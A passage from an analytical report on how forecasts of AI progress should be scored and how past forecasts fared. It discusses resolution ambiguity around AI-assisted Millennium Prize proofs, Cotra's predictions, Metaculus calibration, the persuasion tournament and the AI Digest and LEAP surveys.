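| The Clay Institute awards a prize for either | late 2028 at the earliest |

The first date comes from Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and the next two come from MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Navier–Stokes date is open to dispute because, according to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the problem as written, but the proof relies on an outside force that is missing from the problem as many experts imagine it.

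The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but a prize could still take years. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic and expects an "arduous" journey to human understanding, but doesn't announce a prize. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the proof as code on a personal website instead of publishing a paper, so the two-year wait after publication may not have started. The prize decision for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved before 2026, came seven years after publication. Outsiders may never learn the reasons for a decision, because the institute's rules don't require it to explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022).

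To see how much the choice of date matters, we can turn each set of three probabilities into a distribution over four periods. (The expert column combines separate medians, so it may not match any one expert's forecast.)

| Period in which the milestone falls | Median expert's probability | Log loss | Mayland's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 2.30 | 2% | 3.91 |
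| 2028–2030 | 10% | 2.30 | 38% | 0.97 |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 |
| After 2040, or never | 40% | 0.92 | 20% | 1.61 |

If any of the 2026 events counts, the experts beat Mayland by 1.61. If only a prize counts and the institute awards one in 2029 or 2030, Mayland beats the experts by 1.34. If the prize takes as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture did, they tie.

Choosing among the 2026 dates doesn't change the score here, and it would barely change the score of a forecast of the exact date. Moving the outcome by one day changes the CRPS by at most one day, because the credit for spread doesn't depend on the outcome. Moving it from 2026 to 2030 could change the CRPS by up to four years.

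Mayland was forecasting the institute's acceptance, so penalizing him for the release date would be harsh. But the written criterion requires a credible report by the institute, not a prize, and the institute's statement of 4 December may already be such a report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has to decide which reading applies.

Other similar-sounding forecasts have different criteria. On Metaculus (2024), forecasters predict when an AI system "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from an undated reading, was December 2035. Neither proof clearly qualifies, because Alpöge guided Claude's search and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. On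 a prediction market whose rules appear in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, only an official award counts, and generally only for a positive proof. That would exclude the Navier–Stokes result, because OpenAI solved the versions of the problem that amount to a disproof, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains. These forecasts should not be pooled, because they are about different events.

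### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions

Forecasters who judge their own predictions face similar problems. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made predictions about ten tasks and later scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five fields, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of completing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. The table gives Cotra's verdicts as of 13 August.

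| Field | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | reached | Match a top player with 50 hours' experience of Slay the Spire 2 | not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not reached |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent 4-minute video | close | Make a 10-minute film fit for a festival | not reached |
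| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably reached | Make a much longer or better game | not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | reached | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | ambiguous |

If nothing changed by the end of the year, a generous judge who counted the party, the visual novel and the paper would find that AI had managed four of the five 80% tasks and one of the five 20% tasks, as many as Cotra expected. The average Brier score would be 0.16. A strict judge who counted none of those three would find that AI had managed two of the 80% tasks and none of the 20% tasks, for a score of 0.22. Someone who gave every task a 50% chance would score 0.25, so Cotra's advantage over that forecast would be two-thirds smaller under the strict judge than under the generous one.

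It is unclear whether the party milestone was reached, because nobody had documented an AI organising one. Cotra asked two AI models, and only one answered that it had probably happened anyway. Cotra also suspected that AI agents could do it if someone spent more effort and money than a child's party is worth. AI may be able to do something well before anyone demonstrates it, and Cotra's wording didn't specify which date would count.

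The paper is ambiguous for another reason. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and computers had checked them, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough to publish. Cotra had been thinking mostly about the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". That may well be right, but a forecaster who is also the judge can choose a literal or looser reading of the prediction after seeing the result. Cotra published the reasoning for each verdict, so readers can at least rescore the predictions under a stricter rule.

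### Fixing the version and the judge in advance

The same LEAP panel also answered a much more precise question about the best score AI will achieve on FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems that Todd made forecasts about. Murphy and colleagues specified the three tiers of problems that existed in April 2025, excluding a harder fourth tier then forthcoming, and named the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI, as the judge. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the original set. If that is impossible, it will decide with advice from at least three experts from outside the panel. The institute also has discretion to adjust or reject a score if a model has trained on the problems.

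The Millennium question also named a judge but did not specify what the judge had to do. Wording such as "The Clay Institute has awarded a prize" or "Lean's maintainers have endorsed a proof" would have given a clear date.

Costa recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast specify the benchmark and its version, how scores on different versions will be linked, and the model, tools, computing budget and judge. The computing budget is easy to overlook, but Cotra's party shows that it can determine whether a milestone was reached. Costa also recommends fixing the scoring procedure before the results are known.

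### Scoring when the date is still uncertain

Sometimes the event is clear but its exact date is unknown. If AI fails a test in one year and passes it two years later, the capability arrived at some point in between. An evaluator can then score the probability that the forecast gave to the whole interval from a to b:

−log( F(b) − F(a) ).

When a milestone is known only to have been reached within some interval, a forecast can be scored by the log of the probability it gave to that interval. The censored log score does the same for milestones not yet reached, using the probability given to all dates after the evaluation date. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score if the evaluator fixes the possible intervals in advance, for example by scheduling the tests. Suppose Ana gave a 24% probability to the milestone arriving between years 2 and 4, and Ben gave 13%. If it arrived in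 that interval, Ana's score is 0.61 higher than Ben's, almost the same as her lead of 0.60 when the date is known to be exactly 3 years.

An interval is less suitable when people disagree about which event counts, and it is better to report a score for each event. Suppose a proof appears after 3 years and wins a prize after 8. Ana leads by 0.60 if the proof counts, and Ben leads by 0.23 if the prize does. Scoring the interval from 3 to 8 years puts Ana ahead by 0.24 and hides the fact that the winner depends on which event counts.

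An evaluator who needs a single number could take a weighted average of the two losses, with weights such as 70% for the proof and 30% for the prize. Forecasters would then get the best expected score by reporting a mixture of their distributions for the proof date and the prize date, with the same weights. They can do this only if they know the weights beforehand, so the method suits new questions better than old ones.

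For old forecasts, the evaluator can give a separate score for each reading of the question. On the LEAP question's 2027 deadline, the median expert's log loss is 2.30 if the 2026 proofs count and 0.11 if only a prize counts. Mayland's log loss is 3.91 under the first reading and 0.02 under the second.

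## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Since 2021, several groups have scored forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, though they overestimated some other measures, such as the number of papers on AI. Each exercise had between 10 and 152 resolved questions, but many questions depended on the same few developments. The analyses up to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because most of their questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

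### Metaculus questions up to 2021

The earliest analysis, from July 2021, covered 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. It used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, when the answer was rarely obvious. Seven of the questions were about when a milestone would be reached. Six of those milestones arrived before the community's median date, and five before its lower quartile, so the forecast dates look far too late.

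The other 34 date questions were still open, so the analysis grouped all 41 by the probability the crowd had given to each milestone arriving by then.

| Crowd's probability of arrival by the time of the analysis | Milestones | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

If the crowd was well calibrated, the expected number of arrivals was about 6 with every probability at the bottom of its band and 16 with every one at the top. Seven milestones had arrived, so when the open questions are included, there is no evidence that the crowd underestimated the pace of progress.

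On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, the crowd's median forecasts implied that 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. If the crowd was calibrated and the outcomes were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer is 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of outcomes, the chance rises to about 19%. In its review of this work, Open Philanthropy (2023) describes the evidence that the crowd expected too much progress as weak and inconclusive, which seems right.

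The 16 numerical questions gave a clearer result. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of their forecasts, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight, which suggests the forecasts were too narrow. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.2%. A common surprise about the pace of AI would have pushed most outcomes in the same direction, but eight showed faster progress than forecast and eight slower, so correlation doesn't easily explain the result.

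### The "near chance" dispute

In another analysis, from March 2023, the Metaculus community had an average Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the AI questions. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25, so the community's forecasts looked close to chance. Metaculus replied with scores for all 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 continuous.

Metaculus scored two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with better records, then makes the result more extreme to correct for the tendency of groups to forecast too cautiously.

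| Questions and score | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes/no questions, Brier score | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 (always 50%) |
| 88 continuous questions, CRPS | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 (flat distribution) |

Each score is an average over the life of the question, so a forecast that stood for half that time has half the weight. Metaculus also rescaled every continuous question to a range of 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS figures roughly comparable with the Brier scores.

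Calling the crowd's forecasts on the yes/no questions "near chance" was too harsh, but their margin over chance is not large. A calibrated forecaster who gave every question either 29% or 71% would expect a Brier score of about 0.207. Over 64 independent questions, that would be about 1.8 standard errors better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In a simulation Metaculus ran, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So 64 questions are too few to show whether the crowd was calibrated.

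The result for continuous questions is stronger. When Metaculus resampled the 88 questions, the crowd did as badly as the flat baseline in less than 0.1% of the samples. But resampling treats the questions as independent. If the score differences had a correlation of 0.1, the 88 questions would count as only about nine independent ones. The flat baseline is also easy to beat when a question's range is wide. A bell curve centred on the right answer with a standard deviation of one year has a rescaled CRPS of 0.023 if the range is 10 years and 0.012 if it is 20. A flat forecast scores 0.083 in both cases if the answer is in the middle of the range. The 88 questions have also all resolved, so any date questions among them are about milestones that had already arrived.

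The Community Prediction scored better than the Metaculus Prediction on both CRPS and the log score. On the platform's track record, a reader found average log scores of 0.969 for the Community Prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction. The reader first assumed that lower was better, which made the log score seem to contradict CRPS, but corrected the comment after someone who co-wrote the reply explained that higher is better for this score.

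The size of the Community Prediction's lead depends on the scoring rule. The author described the two predictions as roughly level on CRPS, with the Community Prediction ahead on the log score. On the continuous AI questions with the worst scores, the community was already overconfident. Making its forecast more extreme left even less density at the outcome, which the log score penalizes far more than CRPS does. The same adjustment helped on the yes/no questions, so a correction that improves forecasts of a single probability may worsen forecasts of a full distribution.

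### Biases that cancelled out

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prizes. Forecasters predicted levels, such as the best score on a benchmark or the number of papers in a subfield by a given date. By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved unambiguously. Most of those still open presumably had dates that hadn't arrived, so leaving them out should cause much less bias than leaving out unreached milestones.

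Open Philanthropy computed the PIT value of the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed, after reversing the scale of measures on which lower numbers mean faster progress. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pooled values did not reject a uniform distribution. Taken alone, that result would suggest the forecasts were unbiased.

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but by an amount that chance could explain. The benchmark errors offset the others in the pooled test.

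A pooled test is bad at detecting errors that run in opposite directions. If half the forecasts are one standard deviation too high and half are one too low, the long-run gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is only 0.10. With 69 independent outcomes, the test rejects at a gap of 0.16, so it would usually pass these forecasts.

The differences between categories are less certain because the questions may be correlated. In a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other three categories with p-values below 0.01, but the analysis treated the questions as independent. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, and a shortage of chips affects every question about computing power. If questions within a category had a correlation of 0.5, 20 of them would provide only about as much information as two independent questions. The overestimates may also be weak evidence about AI. Open Philanthropy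 notes that one set of computing questions was about supercomputers used mostly for numerical simulations, and that the number of papers over six months may depend on when conferences are held.

The average log score in the tournament was 0.70, where higher is better and a flat forecast scores zero. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the flat one. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The tournament average was lower despite the prizes, though the questions may have been harder. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to be below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th, so they were too narrow on the low side, like the numerical forecasts in the 2021 analysis.

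Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts did better in an earlier, smaller tournament. Their average log score was 1.77, but on only 11 continuous questions. They seemed too cautious on the 23 yes/no questions. Open Philanthropy's best estimate implies that a forecast of 70% should have been about 85%, though the uncertainty interval just includes perfect calibration.

### Olympiad gold and the persuasion tournament

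From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. The table shows the probabilities each group gave for four AI outcomes and the log losses calculated from them. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests general knowledge and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

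| Outcome | Experts' probability | Log loss | Superforecasters' probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 1.54 | 9.3% | 2.38 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 1.39 | 7.2% | 2.63 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.83 | 20.1% | 1.60 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.45 | 2.3% | 3.77 |

The institute reports that superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Unlike the rest of the average, the three benchmark figures are probabilities for a range of scores that contained the result, so they depend on how wide the range is. A calibrated forecaster whose distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives about 4% to a one-point range around the median and about 20% to a five-point range. If someone divides a forecast into ten equally likely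 ranges, the outcome always lands in one with a 10% probability. A low figure therefore doesn't show bad calibration by itself, but all three scores came out higher than forecasters expected, which does show a miss.

The olympiad figure is close to a PIT value, because it is the probability that the milestone would arrive by a date just after it actually did. AI reached gold in July 2025, so the superforecasters' PIT value is at most about 0.023, and a calibrated forecaster gets a value that low about once in 43 outcomes. But the institute singled out this result because it was surprising, and a calibrated forecaster should expect about one PIT value that low among 38 resolved questions. The olympiad question also asked for a year, so it could have resolved this soon only if the milestone came early.

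Comparing the two groups is safer, because both forecast the same ranges. The experts' total log loss on the four outcomes was 4.2 lower. If the outcomes were independent and the two groups were equally likely beforehand to be closer to the truth, the odds are about 65 to 1 that the experts' forecasts were closer. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the four would carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds would fall to roughly 5 to 1.

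Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, for example. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters.

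Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. A general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would produce both results, so the AI questions alone aren't strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better.

The institute also compared participants' forecasts with those of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either formula, but both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggested that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

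These comparisons combine all the fields. The institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores changed quickly, so a no-change forecast is very unlikely to have done well on them. The tournament's results don't justify preferring a no-change forecast for AI, but they are a good reason to include a trend line for comparison in any future exercise.

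### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which people predicted at the end of 2024 where AI would stand a year later. The 421 respondents came mainly from social media and the newsletter of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They were far from typical, as half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

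Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. The median forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' medians. The last column covers respondents who chose to add an 80% interval.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
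| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

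The benchmark forecasts look good. Four of the five results were above the median, but two were only just above it, and if each result independently had an even chance of being above it, four or more would be 19% of the time.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median, however, combined two large errors that offset each other, as in Open Philanthropy's categories. On 20 December 2024, in the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The later group may have overshot partly because the 24% score came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured o3 at no more than about 19%.

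Outdated starting figures also contributed to two of the misses. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving their error. The starting revenue figure used an August number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. Most of the revenue error therefore came from failing to foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

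Of all 906 intervals, about 77% held the result, close to the 80% that a calibrated group would achieve. If the intervals were independent, that figure would be accurate to within about 3 points either way. But they concern only seven outcomes. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% range from about 67% to 87%, and even that assumes the seven outcomes are unrelated. (OSWorld's share may also be out of date, because its result rose from 66.3% after Epoch AI first published the review.)

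The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' danger in four areas. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, which left three questions. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the chemical, biological and nuclear question because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but the final results count it as a yes. The average Brier score is 0.26 with that question and 0.14 without it. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the judges' decision on that question determines whether the crowd did worse or much better than a constant 50%.

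According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method. Scores on the leaderboard range from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. Neither that post nor Epoch AI's review gives the formula, so readers can't tell from them whether the scoring rule was proper. The long tail of very bad scores suggests that the rule penalized confident mistakes heavily.

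The leaderboard shows why forecasts should date from the same day. Daniel Kokotajlo finished 41st of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3. Someone with a good overall rank can also be wrong on individual topics. Ajeya Cotra came 3rd, but she writes on Planned Obsolescence that her revenue forecast was much too low.

### Early results for 2026

LEAP, the expert panel that answered the Millennium Prize question, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Many of its first forecasts are for the end of 2026, so its results so far are preliminary.

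In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

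The miss is large, but the measurement is rough. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that GPT-5.2 was scored on only 15 problems, of which it solved five. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The question also asks for the best score by any model, which favours lucky ones. If ten models each had an independent 20% chance of solving each problem, the best score would average 37%. Real models tend to solve the same problems, so luck would add less. Forecasters who thought only about a typical model's ability would still have guessed too low.

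In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is stricter than the 50% version. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's opening and three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

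Superforecasters were slightly more optimistic than experts this time. They also expected AI to reach an 8-hour horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on all four AI outcomes, so a group's past errors may not reliably predict its future ones.

Todd collected more comparisons in October 2026, and most show forecasts that were too low:

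- Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The total reached $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.
- *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By its authors' estimate, though, events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.
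- In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics. AI did so in 2026.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours the conclusion that they were too low. A record can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends. An early list of misses will therefore contain too many underestimates, just as a list of reached milestones contains too many early arrivals. For example, the one forecast of Todd's that looks too high, a median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, was still open.

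The misses are also related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of the forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low. Three of Todd's five outcomes fell inside the stated intervals, and the other two showed faster progress. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster with five independent outcomes would have three or fewer fall inside about a quarter of the time.

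Errors that recur in different periods are better evidence of bias than many errors from one period. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, with MATH scores landing far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks up to 2023, and forecasts erred in the same direction in the persuasion tournament up to 2025 and in LEAP after that. Because these periods overlap and MATH appears in more than one exercise, the exercises amount to perhaps three separate tests. The forecasts in three tests would all err in the same direction by chance one time in four. The size of the errors makes chance a less likely explanation than that, but not every group of forecasters underestimated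 progress. The AI Digest respondents, who expected much faster progress than most people, were about right on average for 2025.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Many readers want a track record mainly to decide whom to trust about the next few decades. For the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than the rest.

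A weak relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk could still exist. If the calculation included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people, the correlation between skill and risk views could be as high as 0.28. But the data rule out a strong relationship, which anyone would need in order to settle the dispute about long-run risk using short-run accuracy.

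The AI Digest survey produced a similar result when respondents were grouped by when they expected AI to surpass human workers. On the five benchmarks, those who expected this by 2030 scored −0.014 on average and those who expected it later scored 0.059, where higher is better. Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39 for the difference. The test compares hundreds of people, but they all forecast the same five results, so even a very small p-value would have shown only that one group's views fitted 2025 better.

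The respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests that, on a naive reading, these results put AI roughly on track for that date. Respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well, which weakens this argument, since the same reasoning would support their dates too. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what high scores mean. Some people with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that AI's usefulness in real work will improve nearly as much.

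Evidence about longer horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy found that accuracy was no worse on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved within one year, but two years is still a short horizon. Sarma and colleagues describe how a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 identified people who consistently forecast better than others, but they call extending such methods to long-horizon questions an open problem.

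The persuasion tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will beat the superforecasters by 2.2 on the log score. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will win by only 0.08, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of either group. Evidence about which group forecasts better may therefore accumulate slowly.
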